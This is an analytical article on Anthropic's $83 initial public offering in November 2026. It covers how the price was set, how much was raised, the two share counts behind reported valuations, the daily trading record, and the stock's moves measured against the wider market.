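# Anthropic's Fall Below Its $83 IPO Price in November 2026

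## The offering, and what a close below the offer price means

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, after its first sale of shares to the general public, an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. The IPO was the largest on record. On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, the stock closed at $81.91, its first close below the offer price. By early December it had climbed to a record high. How much the dip matters depends a good deal on how the $83 price was set and who paid it.

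### How Anthropic arrived at $83

Before a company lists, its shares have no public market price, so the company and its underwriters, the banks it hires for the offering, have to set one by consulting investors. The company first files a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business, accounts and risks. It then names a price range and holds a roadshow, a series of meetings where managers and bankers pitch the shares to large investors. Those investors place orders stating how many shares they want and often the most they would pay. On the evening before trading begins, the company and the underwriters review the orders, set a single offer price and decide how many shares each investor gets. The underwriters buy the shares from the company at that price, less a fee, and sell them to investors at the full offer price.

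Anthropic took a little under six months to go public. It gave the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, according to *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide to the stock, which draws on the filings. When it filed publicly on 26 October, it had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price (Anthropic, 2026). It opened the roadshow on 10 November with 825 million shares on offer at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling about 801 million of them, and its seven co-founders were selling the other 24 million.

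That range was cautious. AI stocks were selling off, and the top of the range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some news outlets had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that terms for a somewhat larger and higher-priced offering had gone to the banks the night before and were withdrawn within hours.

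A week later, the official range was still $70 to $78. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, shows that range and 825 million shares on its cover and leaves the offer price blank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Guidance Reaches $78 or More as Filed Range Holds* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was privately steering investors towards at least $78. The next evening, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million.

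The banks set the price $5 above the top of the range and raised the number of shares by 19% on the same night, which they could hardly have done without a large number of orders. But a bigger offering at a higher price also uses up demand. An investor who gets a full allotment on Wednesday evening has less reason to buy more on Thursday, and that may be part of why the stock found so little support in its first days. The order book is private, so this explanation is a guess.

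### What the sale raised, and why the totals differ

The underwriters also had a 30-day option to buy 147 million more shares from Anthropic at the offer price, and they used all of it at once. Such options are standard and help banks steady the price of a new stock. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares had been sold for gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion went to the company and about $2 billion to the co-founders.

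Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold 313 million shares in a private placement, a sale to a few chosen buyers that is not registered with the SEC. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, paid $83 a share, or $26.0 billion in all. They received Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as the listed Class A stock but no vote, and which generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated party. According to Bercea, Google and Nvidia bought about $10 billion each. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts AMD's purchase at $2.5 billion and Broadcom's at about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together.

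The placement is poor evidence that seven well-informed companies thought $83 was a fair price. They had committed to a dollar amount by 10 November, whatever the IPO price turned out to be, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some of the money also came from earlier agreements. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion in financing, on conditions, and its purchase used up half of that. AMD's purchase counts against an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock. Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion was financing that Anthropic had already disclosed and now received sooner, without the conditions.

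With an option and a placement on top of the basic offering, reporters can arrive at any of four totals without making a mistake:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | 980 million Class A shares at $83 |
| $93.5 billion | the same, plus the underwriters' 147 million option shares |
| $107.3 billion | 980 million Class A shares, plus the private placement |
| $119.5 billion | all Class A shares, option included, plus the private placement |

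The lower figures date from before the banks had used their option. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) still used $81.3 billion plus $26 billion on 25 November. The option shares also gave Anthropic the record. It raised $93.5 billion with them, compared with the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised when it listed in June (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026), and would have ranked second without them.

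After the co-founders' share, fees and expenses, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner.

### Two market values

A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, and there are two accepted ways to count the shares. Basic market value counts the shares that exist now. Fully diluted market value also counts the shares that would be created if every option, stock award and convertible note became stock. The two values are usually close for a mature company, but Anthropic has promised a great deal of stock that it has not yet issued, so at the offer price they differ by about $400 billion.

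Articles available on 24 November gave valuations of the company that differed by about $500 billion. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) put it at about $1.5 trillion, at a share price of $82.78. Faisal, citing Dow Jones Market Data, put it at $999.5 billion, at the day's low of $75.61. Those share prices are only 9% apart, so most of the gap in valuation comes from the share count.

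Dividing $999.5 billion by $75.61 gives 13.22 billion shares. That matches the number which, in Bercea's reading of the final prospectus of 18 November, would be outstanding after the offering and the placement. For the fully diluted count Bercea adds the options, restricted stock units (promises of shares, mostly to staff) and other commitments in the same document, and gets about 18.14 billion. Parekh's figures for the November range, $1.26 trillion at $70 and $1.4 trillion at $78, imply about 18 billion too, so the larger count looks sound. Applied to the same prices, the two counts give:

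| Share price | Basic (13.22 billion shares) | Fully diluted (18.14 billion shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $115.10, highest price on 19 November | $1.52 trillion | $2.09 trillion |
| $83.00, offer price | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| $81.91, close on 24 November | $1.08 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $75.61, lowest price on 24 November | $1.00 trillion | $1.37 trillion |

The basic value excludes claims on the company that employees and partners already hold. The fully diluted value counts some options that may never become stock, and it leaves out the money that holders would have to pay to exercise them. Either measure can be used to follow the company over time, but taking the peak from one and the low from the other exaggerates the fall. "Above $2 trillion" on Thursday and "below $1 trillion" on Tuesday suggests the company lost half its value, when the share price had fallen 34% from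 its highest point to its lowest.

The headline about $1 trillion is doubtful for another reason. Zinner notes that the ownership percentages in the prospectus leave out the underwriters' option shares. The count of 13.22 billion shares probably leaves them out too. If so, about 13.37 billion shares existed by 24 November, and at $75.61 a share the company would have been worth about $1.01 trillion and would never have fallen below $1 trillion.

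The same confusion had surrounded the price range. Nolan gave $1.4 trillion for its top end, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave $1.02 trillion, which only makes sense on the basic share count. If a market-data website's share count for Anthropic is far below 13 billion, its market value will be far too low. For example, counting only the 1.127 billion shares from the IPO would give about $92 billion at the close of 24 November. Readers can check for this error by dividing the quoted market value by the share price, which gives the share count the site used.

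### Offer price, opening price and close

Investors could buy Class A stock at $83 only if the underwriters allotted them shares, and requesting shares did not guarantee an allotment. Most of the stock went to institutions. Bercea reports that individual investors, in the United States and abroad, got less than 20% of the shares, through brokers that included Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*TRADE.

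Everyone else had to wait for the stock to start trading on the exchange. It opened at about 11:50 a.m. New York time on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The stock touched $115.10 and then dropped. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it was well below $100 within minutes. Buyers who paid $111.50 or more therefore bought at the very start of trading, and many of them presumably had orders waiting for the first trade.

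The close is the official last price of the regular trading day. In *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, Nolan (2026) recorded a close of $97.17 on 19 November. News reports sometimes use prices from before the close. BNN Bloomberg published its story of the fall below $83 at 6:27 a.m. on 24 November, more than nine hours before the close, when the stock stood at $82.59 in premarket trading. A stock that trades below its offer price before the session can still close above it, but Anthropic's closed below $83 that day, so 24 November counts as its first close below the offer price.

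How much that close hurt depended on the price a holder had paid:

| Bought at | Loss at the close of 24 November |
|---|---|
| $83.00, the offer price | 1.3% |
| $97.17, the first day's close | 16% |
| $111.50, the opening price | 27% |

Investors who bought at the $83 offer price had lost about a dollar a share. The heavy losses fell on people who had never been able to buy at that price. Anthropic lost nothing directly, since it had collected its money on 20 November. As Zinner points out, later trades are between investors and do not change what the company raised.

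Underwriters usually set the offer price below the level at which they expect a stock to trade, so that their clients start with a gain. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), this is why a fall below the offer price often looks bad. The discount has been wiped out, and either the bankers misjudged demand or demand has weakened since the offering.

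Some of that applies to Anthropic, but the company had raised its price only a few days before the stock fell below it. The 24 November close of $81.91 was $3.91 above the top of the 10 November range, and even the day's low of $75.61 was within that range. This is less reassuring than it looks, because companies like to publish a range they expect to beat, and by 17 November investors were already hearing $78 or more. Still, if Anthropic had priced at $78 and the stock had traded as it did, the close would have been 5% above the offer price.

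## The trading record from 19 November to early December

Anthropic's stock traded on eleven days between its listing and the first weekend of December. It closed below $83 on two of them, by $1.09 on 24 November and by 21 cents on 25 November. News reports cover every close, but for several days they give only the percentage change. A dagger marks prices calculated from those changes, and a dash marks a price that the reports leave out.

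| Session | Open | High | Low | Close | Close against $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 19 Nov | $111.50 | $115.10 | – | $97.17 | +17.1% |
| Fri 20 Nov | – | – | $83.05 | $88.91† | +7.1% |
| Mon 23 Nov | – | – | – | $87.60† | +5.5% |
| Tue 24 Nov | – | – | $75.61 | $81.91 | −1.3% |
| Wed 25 Nov | $78.00 | – | $73.85 (probable date) | $82.79 | −0.3% |
| Fri 27 Nov | – | – | – | $91.88 | +10.7% |
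| Mon 30 Nov | – | – | – | $106.45 | +28.3% |
| Tue 1 Dec | – | – | – | $110.76† | +33.4% |
| Wed 2 Dec | $106.65 | – | – | $111.78 | +34.7% |
| Thu 3 Dec | – | $123.18 or more | – | $121.04† | +45.8% |
| Fri 4 Dec | – | $126.00 or more† | $112.60 or less† | $126.00† | +51.8% |

Volume figures exist only for parts of 19 November and 3 December and for all of 4 December, so the table has no volume column.

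### The slide to $81.91

Anthropic's stock fell $33.19 from its peak to the close on 24 November. The first session, on 19 November, accounted for $17.93 of that, or 54%, nearly all of it in the first half hour. The stock was close to $97 within about 30 minutes of the first trade, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). It also finished the day there, then slipped to $92.60 in after-hours trading.

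EconoTimes puts trading in the first minute at about $15 billion, roughly twice the figure for SpaceX's listing in June. At $111.50 a share, that is about 135 million shares, or 12% of the shares sold in the IPO. If the buyers held on, their stock was worth about $11 billion at the close on 24 November.

On Friday 20 November the shares fell as low as $83.05 and, by Nolan's account, hovered around $86 for part of the session. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*, records that low and a close of $88.30, but the close is probably wrong. An article on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, 东方财富网's *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价* (2026), has the stock ending the following week at $91.88, up 3.34% on the week, which implies a 20 November close of $88.91. Phillips published 17 minutes after trading ended and may have used the last ordinary trade instead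 of the official price from Nasdaq's closing auction. The two figures differ by 61 cents, and both are well above $83.

Shortly before 3 p.m. on Monday, 23 November, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the shares were sliding while other AI stocks rose. Monday's close also has to be calculated. Faisal describes Tuesday's close of $81.91 as a 6.5% fall, which puts Monday's close between $87.56 and $87.65. Dina gives an early Tuesday price of $82.78, down 5.4%, which puts it between $87.46 and $87.55. The ranges are about a cent apart, so $87.60 should be close to the actual figure.

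The stock fell unevenly in the sessions after its debut, losing 8.5% on Friday, 1.5% on Monday and 6.5% on Tuesday, although *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) calls the decline a steady erosion.

On Tuesday 24 November the stock traded as low as $81.28 before the opening bell, as Faisal notes, and by midday it was near $76. Inquisitr repeated two figures for the drop, 13% from CNBC and "nearly 12%" from TechCrunch. Monday's close was about $87.60, so a price of $76 is a fall of 13%, and CNBC's figure is correct. After touching $75.61, which was 8.9% below the offer price, the stock recovered more than $6 and closed at $81.91, down 6.5% for the day.

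### The second close below $83, and the low of $73.85

The stock closed below its $83 offer price either once or twice, depending on whether it did so on Wednesday 25 November. CNBC's account, as relayed in AiSeek's automated news summary *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), mentions only a Tuesday close below $83.

Anthropic closed below its $83 offer price on two consecutive trading days, the second of which was Wednesday 25 November. The stock opened that day at $78.00, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies* (2026) shows it at $82.79 at 4:40 p.m. (The headline is misleading, since the 6.1% is measured from the morning's open.) That quote came 40 minutes after the close, so it doesn't prove the closing price by itself, but the next session's figures do. On Friday 27 November the stock gained 10.98% and finished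 at $91.88, which means the previous close was $82.79. 东方财富网 also states that Friday's rise ended two consecutive closes below the offer price.

The stock closed below $83 twice, but the count shouldn't carry much weight because Wednesday's close was only 22 cents below. US markets were shut on Thursday for Thanksgiving, so the whole episode ran from Tuesday morning to Friday. The Friday closes were $88.91, $91.88 and about $126, so an investor who looked only at those would not have known that the stock had been below its offer price.

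The lowest reported trade, at $73.85, most likely took place on Wednesday 25 November, though this is an inference. AiSeek dates it only to the week of 23 November. Dina reports that the stock first fell below $83 on Tuesday, which rules out Monday, and Tuesday's low was $75.61. To reach $73.85 on Friday, the stock would have had to drop 11% from Wednesday's close and then climb 24%, all in a shortened session, and that day's reports describe no such swing. On Wednesday the stock opened at $78.00 and would have had to fall only another 5%. The trade could also have come in the thin market before Wednesday's opening bell.

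If it is right, the stock hit its lowest price, $73.85, on a day when it closed up 1.1%, so the lowest trade and the lowest close were on different days. The $73.85 trade was 11% below the offer price and 36% below the 19 November peak.

### The climb to about $126

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) correctly dated the 10.98% gain to Friday 27 November. Nine days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gave the same gain and the same $91.88 close for "Friday", which by then meant 4 December. The stock had closed above $120 on 3 December, so a close of $91.88 would have been a loss of about 24%. The later article evidently repeated the 27 November figures.

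On Monday 30 November the stock rose another 15.9% to $106.45, its first close above $100. AiSeek calls this the first time the shares had climbed above $100, but they had opened at $111.50 on their first day. *Anthropic盘前下跌3.75%，报102.46美元* (2026), from 每日经济新闻, reports a quote of $102.46 before the next morning's open, down 3.75%, which implies the same $106.45 close.

Despite that early quote, the stock closed up 4.05% on Tuesday 1 December, according to 第一财经's *龙头科技股涨跌互现，Anthropic收涨4.05%* (2026), which works out at $110.76. On Wednesday it opened nearly 4% lower, at $106.65, but had reached $112.71 by 10:20 a.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). It closed at $111.78.

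Anthropic closed at $121.04 on Thursday 3 December. This is the close most likely to be misquoted, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) says the stock "finished at $119.68", up 7.1%, after a high of $123.18 and on volume of about 118 million shares. The article is timed at 6:01 p.m. UTC, or 1:01 p.m. in New York, three hours before trading ended, so its price, high and volume must be part-day figures. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), posted seven minutes after the close, reports a gain of 8.3%, which gives a close of about $121.06. The more precise $121.04 comes from 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, which quotes a price of $114.44 on Friday morning, down 5.45% from Thursday's close.

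The error affects the last close in the record, because reports of Friday 4 December give a percentage but no price. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) reports that the stock closed up 4.1% at a record. That implies a close of about $126.00, give or take 6 cents, if the previous close was $121.04, or $124.59 if it was $119.68. According to its disclaimer, the article is AI-generated, so it deserves some caution, but its other numbers fit. It gives a recent cumulative gain of nearly 54%, and a rise from $81.91 to $126.00 is 53.8%.

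It also puts Friday's turnover at $21.6 billion, the third highest of any US stock that day. At that session's prices, this is between 170 and 190 million shares. Dollar turnover in the first minute of trading on 19 November was more than two-thirds as high.

On Friday the stock set a record of $124.17 soon after the open and was then on course for a seventh straight gain, as 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨，盘中创上市新高，将于12月21日纳入纳指100* reported. By 9:47 a.m. it had fallen to $114.44. Twenty minutes later it was down 7%, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026), which implies a price of about $112.60. It then rose about 12% to its highest close so far.

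The price record shows to the minute when the stock moved, and by how much, but not why. 商业侦探社 attributes Friday's rise partly to the stock's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 index. That news was public by 9:41 a.m., before most of the morning's fall, so it leaves at least that fall unexplained. Inquisitr reported on the afternoon of 24 November that the cause of that day's fall was not immediately clear, and the prices don't make it clearer. One big holder selling, many investors changing their minds about the company, or a bad day for technology stocks could each have produced the same $81.91 price.

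### Gains and losses by purchase price

Share prices show how much investors gained or lost, as long as their purchase price is known. The figures below exclude fees and taxes and assume the buyer kept the shares.

| Bought at | Return at $81.91 (24 Nov) | Return at about $126 (4 Dec) | First close back above the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00, offer price | −1.3% | +51.8% | 27 November |
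| $97.17, first day's close | −15.7% | +29.7% | 30 November |
| $111.50, opening price | −26.5% | +13.0% | 2 December |
| $115.10, first day's peak | −28.8% | +9.5% | 3 December |

Investors who bought at the opening price had a loss at each of the first eight closes. Recovering from a 26.5% loss took a 36% gain, and the stock did this on 2 December, closing 28 cents above the opening price. On Friday 4 December it closed at $126, higher than any price it had reached before that day, so everyone who had bought on an earlier day and held was in profit.

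The recovery did not narrow the gap between the two main groups of buyers, those allotted shares at $83 and those who bought at the $111.50 open. The same sum bought 34% more shares at $83, so an allotment was worth 34% more than an equal investment made at the open, whether the stock stood at $81.91 or at $126.

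## The fall and recovery compared with the wider market

Anthropic listed while the stock market was falling. On Anthropic's first trading day, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost 2.0%, its sixth loss in a row. It lost another 3.7% the next day. Almost any technology stock would have fallen that week, so the market accounts for part of Anthropic's drop from $97.17 to $81.91.

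### Taking out the market's movement

Economists do this with an event study. They take a share's return over some period and subtract the return that the market's own movement would lead them to expect:

market-adjusted return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta measures how much a share tends to move when the market moves. A share with a beta of 2 tends to move twice as much as the index, so if the index loses 3% and the share loses 8%, the market accounts for 6 percentage points of the loss. The other 2 points come from news about the company or from chance.

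Analysts normally estimate beta from months of daily returns before the event. They use the same returns to measure how far the share strays from the market on an ordinary day, and so to judge whether a given gap is unusual. Anthropic had traded for four days by 24 November, far too few to do either. The results below therefore assume betas of 1, 1.5 and 2, and cannot be tested for statistical significance. A gap of one or two percentage points means little for a stock that moved more than 6% on three of its first four days.

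| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov | 7,323.63 | 24,429.89 | – |
| 19 Nov | 7,175.83 (−2.0%) | 23,879.20 (−2.3%) | about 9,420 |
| 20 Nov | 6,910.39 (−3.7%) | 22,617.73 (−5.3%) | about 8,400 (−11%) |
| 23 Nov | 7,237.17 (+4.7%) | 24,089.56 (+6.5%) | about 9,580 (+14.0%) |
| 24 Nov | 7,201.09 (−0.5%) | 23,733.54 (−1.5%) | about 8,830 (−7.9%) |
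| 25 Nov | 7,182.78 (−0.3%) | 23,585.80 (−0.6%) | – |
| 27 Nov | about 7,298 (+1.6%) | about 24,130 (+2.3%) | – |

The S&P 500 and Nasdaq closes up to 25 November come from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) and *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). Some were calculated by reversing the reported daily or weekly change. For 18 November, APA's *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich, Nasdaq stabilisiert sich* (2026) gives a slightly lower Nasdaq close of 24,383.69, which would change the results by less than half a point.

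The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share listed on the exchange. The Nasdaq-100, which holds only the exchange's largest non-financial companies, would be the more natural comparison, but news reports rarely give its close. dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) is an exception, giving a close of 27,116 for 18 November. Using the Composite instead probably makes little difference. On the morning of 20 November, the Nasdaq-100 was down 1.5% and the Composite 1.55%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股再次走弱 费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至5%* (2026).

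The chip index levels are estimates worked back from intraday quotes in that article and in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至9%，报8721.36点* (2026). The closing changes come from 第一财经's *芯片股涨势汹汹，费城半导体指数收涨14.03%* (2026) for 23 November and 中金在线's *全球市场* (2026) for 24 November.

The 1.6% and 2.3% in the last row must be Friday's gains alone, although EconoTimes' *Wall Street Ends Thanksgiving Week Higher* (2026) presents them as gains for the week. The S&P 500 was already up 3.9% for the week by Wednesday, and Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, called the week the market's strongest in more than a year.

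### From $83 and from $97.17

Measured to the close of 24 November, the two possible starting points give opposite verdicts.

| Starting point | Anthropic | Index | Adjusted, beta 1 | Adjusted, beta 1.5 | Adjusted, beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00, 18 Nov | −1.3% | S&P 500, −1.7% | +0.4 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| $83.00, 18 Nov | −1.3% | Nasdaq Composite, −2.9% | +1.5 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| $97.17, 19 Nov | −15.7% | S&P 500, +0.4% | −16.1 | −16.2 | −16.4 |
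| $97.17, 19 Nov | −15.7% | Nasdaq Composite, −0.6% | −15.1 | −14.8 | −14.5 |
| $97.17, 19 Nov | −15.7% | Chip index, about −6% | about −9 | about −6 | about −3 |

Investors who were allotted shares at $83 lost slightly less than they would have lost in an index fund, although the difference is too small to count as outperformance. Given what the market did after the IPO, there is no sign that the banks set the offer price too high.

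Measured from $97.17, the stock clearly did not keep the value it had reached in open trading. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were both within 1% of their 19 November closes by 24 November, so the choice of beta hardly matters for them. Anthropic had lost about 15 percentage points more than either. Only the chip index can account for much of the loss, and only with a beta of 2. A beta that high is hard to justify, because it would mean that Anthropic reacts twice as strongly as an index that had itself moved by 8% to 14% a day.

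The two conclusions differ because of the first session. Anthropic rose 17.1% on a day when the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, a market-adjusted gain of 19 to 22 percentage points. It lost most of that gain over the next three sessions.

APA's *US-Börsen trotz Anthropic-Plus im Späthandel sehr schwach* (2026) reported a suggestion that investors had sold other technology shares on 19 November to buy Anthropic. If so, the offering itself pushed the index down, and the $83 result, which subtracts the index's fall, overstates how well the stock did. But the effect was probably small, because more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, according to ABC News, and few investors would sell supermarket and bank shares to buy one AI company's stock.

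### The November sell-off

AI shares began falling before Anthropic opened its roadshow. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 11.48% on 5 November and recovered part of the loss the next morning, according to EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026).

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, amid a scandal over his personal conduct. Besides the loss of Huang, investors worried about the loss of Nvidia's vendor financing, the loans and guarantees that had helped its customers pay for their data centres. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026), the fund manager Thomas Hayes said this support was over and called the resignation "a short-term death blow to the industry". The bank HSBC cut its price target for Nvidia from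 $360 to $170.

Strong results from Nvidia the following week did not help much. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, an analyst at the broker IG told APA that a successful IPO might give the battered AI sector the lift it needed. But on 20 November Nvidia fell 14%, AMD more than 13% and SpaceX more than 7%, according to 第一财经's *美股三大指数大幅收跌 费城半导体指数跌近11%* (2026). In Tokyo the technology investor SoftBank lost 14.5%, and Taiwan's market dropped 6.7%. The S&P 500 ended that week about 12% below its October record, and Nvidia had its worst week since 2008, according to BNN Bloomberg.

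### Were the reported causes new?

*Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, attributed the sell-off to Nvidia's uncertain role as a backstop for the industry and to the Democrats' sweep of the midterm elections, which could make data centres harder to approve. Tangermann also pointed to the election, since politicians who had campaigned against data centres would soon control Congress. BNN Bloomberg added stretched valuations, the amount being spent on computing infrastructure, and rising interest rates.

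All of these could plausibly lower an AI developer's value. In *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026), the StoneX analyst Fiona Cincotta explains that a slower data-centre build-out would slow Anthropic's development, which would hold back its future revenue and valuation. Higher interest rates raise the cost of building and reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away.

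The election results, Huang's resignation and interest rates do not easily explain the timing of the fall, because investors knew about all three when they agreed to pay $83. They had known the election results for two weeks and about the resignation for six days. On 13 November the yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.14%, and traders saw an 87% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. By 24 November that chance was about 97%, a small change compared with a loss of 15 points. Investors can come to take an old worry more seriously, and they seem to have done so in the rout of 20 November, but the worry itself does not explain why they changed their minds that day.

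Apple's plans for an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, were fresh news and directly relevant to Anthropic because such an agent could compete with Claude. Bloomberg linked the plans to the stock's drop in after-hours trading on 19 November. The timing is decent evidence for that link, but the plans explain little of what followed. By Friday's close the Nasdaq had fallen 5.3%. If Anthropic's stock tends to move 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq (a beta of 1.5), the expected loss was 7.9%, close to the actual 8.5%. With a beta of 1, about 3 percentage points of the loss remain to be explained by Apple's plans or other factors.

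There were also new developments on 24 November. Xinhua's report cites the prospect of further US tariffs and a fall in Nvidia's shares after their jump the day before. That day's selling was concentrated in AI. Technology shares fell nearly 3% while most other sectors rose. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) also describes this split. Nvidia lost 5.9%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lost nearly 12%. Anthropic's 6.5% fall looks ordinary beside those. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, so it is a poor comparison for the day Anthropic first closed below its offer price.

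### The rally that Anthropic missed

On Monday 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31.5%. The chip index gained 14.0% and the Nasdaq 6.5%. Anthropic fell 1.5% despite the rally, which suggests that the wider market had not caused its earlier decline.

| Session | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Adjusted, beta 1 | Adjusted, beta 1.5 | Adjusted, beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
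| 20 Nov | −8.5% | −5.3% | −3.2 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| 23 Nov | −1.5% | +6.5% | −8.0 | −11.2 | −14.5 |
| 24 Nov | −6.5% | −1.5% | −5.0 | −4.3 | −3.5 |

Of the three days, Monday had the smallest price change but by far the largest shortfall against the market. It accounts for about half of the total shortfall at a beta of 1 and about nine-tenths at a beta of 2. Anthropic fell less than the chip index on Friday and Tuesday, so its entire shortfall against that index came on Monday.

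The rally lifted large buyers of chips as well as hardware companies, which matters for this comparison because Anthropic buys computing power, while Nvidia sells it. The biggest gains went to hardware, with the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron up about 20% and 19%. That morning Google was also up 6%, Meta 5.6%, Microsoft 4.3% and Amazon 4.1%, according to 东方财富网's *美股科技股及AI硬件股涨幅持续扩大 英伟达涨幅扩大至36%* (2026). If investors had marked Anthropic down because Nvidia might stop supporting AI companies, Huang's return should have removed some of that worry.

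It seems more likely that something specific to Anthropic's shares held them back. Some investors may have sold Anthropic to buy Nvidia, or holders of new shares may have been selling regardless of how the rest of the market moved. These explanations differ in who was selling, which can't be determined from index returns.

The sell-off brought Anthropic's stock close to its $83 offer price, but the stock would not have closed below that price if it had matched the Nasdaq's rally on Monday. It would have closed at about $94.70 that day, and Tuesday's 6.5% drop would then have taken it to about $88.50.

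### The recovery

The stock rose 53.8% in the seven sessions between the close on 24 November and the close on 4 December. If it moved twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), the S&P 500 would have had to gain 27% to account for that rise. The index gained about 5.6% in the whole of Thanksgiving week, its best week in more than a year. Even without exact index levels for December, this gap is large enough to show that most of the recovery was specific to Anthropic.

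On Wednesday 25 November the stock still seemed to be following the market. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) listed Anthropic among the morning's losers after new inflation data and tariff proposals. The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before recovering almost completely. Anthropic also recovered from a weak opening, so Wednesday is even more likely to be the date of the $73.85 low.

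Technology shares rallied broadly on Friday 27 November. By midday the storage maker SanDisk was up 14.2% and Micron 6.6%, while Nvidia was flat, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Gains 2% as AI and Chip Shares Rebound at Midday* (2026). The Nasdaq's 2.3% gain accounts for between 2 and 5 percentage points of Anthropic's 11.0% gain. Some of the rest may have been Anthropic catching up with Monday's rally. Even after Friday's jump, Anthropic was up only 3.3% for the week, compared with about 6.7% for the Nasdaq.

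Anthropic's 15.9% gain on Monday 30 November is harder to explain. Revell (2026), in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*, reports that the main indexes rose. EconoTimes' *U.S. Equities Follow Monday's Technology-Led Post-Thanksgiving Advance* (2026) links to an earlier report that put the Nasdaq's gain at 1.5%, possibly before the close. That leaves about 13 points for other causes. From that day on, the stock was ahead of the market measured from either $83 or $97.17.

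According to AiSeek, the New York Post attributed much of the excitement to encryption. Investors had speculated for days that Anthropic would announce a way to break post-quantum encryption, the newer codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The rumour had some basis, because on 30 November four papers appeared on lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie several of these codes, and Anthropic said an internal Claude model had discovered the results. The security company Cloudflare called the work theoretical and said it did not affect systems in use.

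The timing fits, but a rise in shares on a day of rumours is weak evidence that the rumours caused it. A pattern across stocks that only encryption news could easily produce would be better evidence. If encryption news caused the jump on Friday 27 November, companies that sell protection should have gained, and companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, should have lost. Crypto-linked shares rose along with everything else that day, which counts against that explanation.

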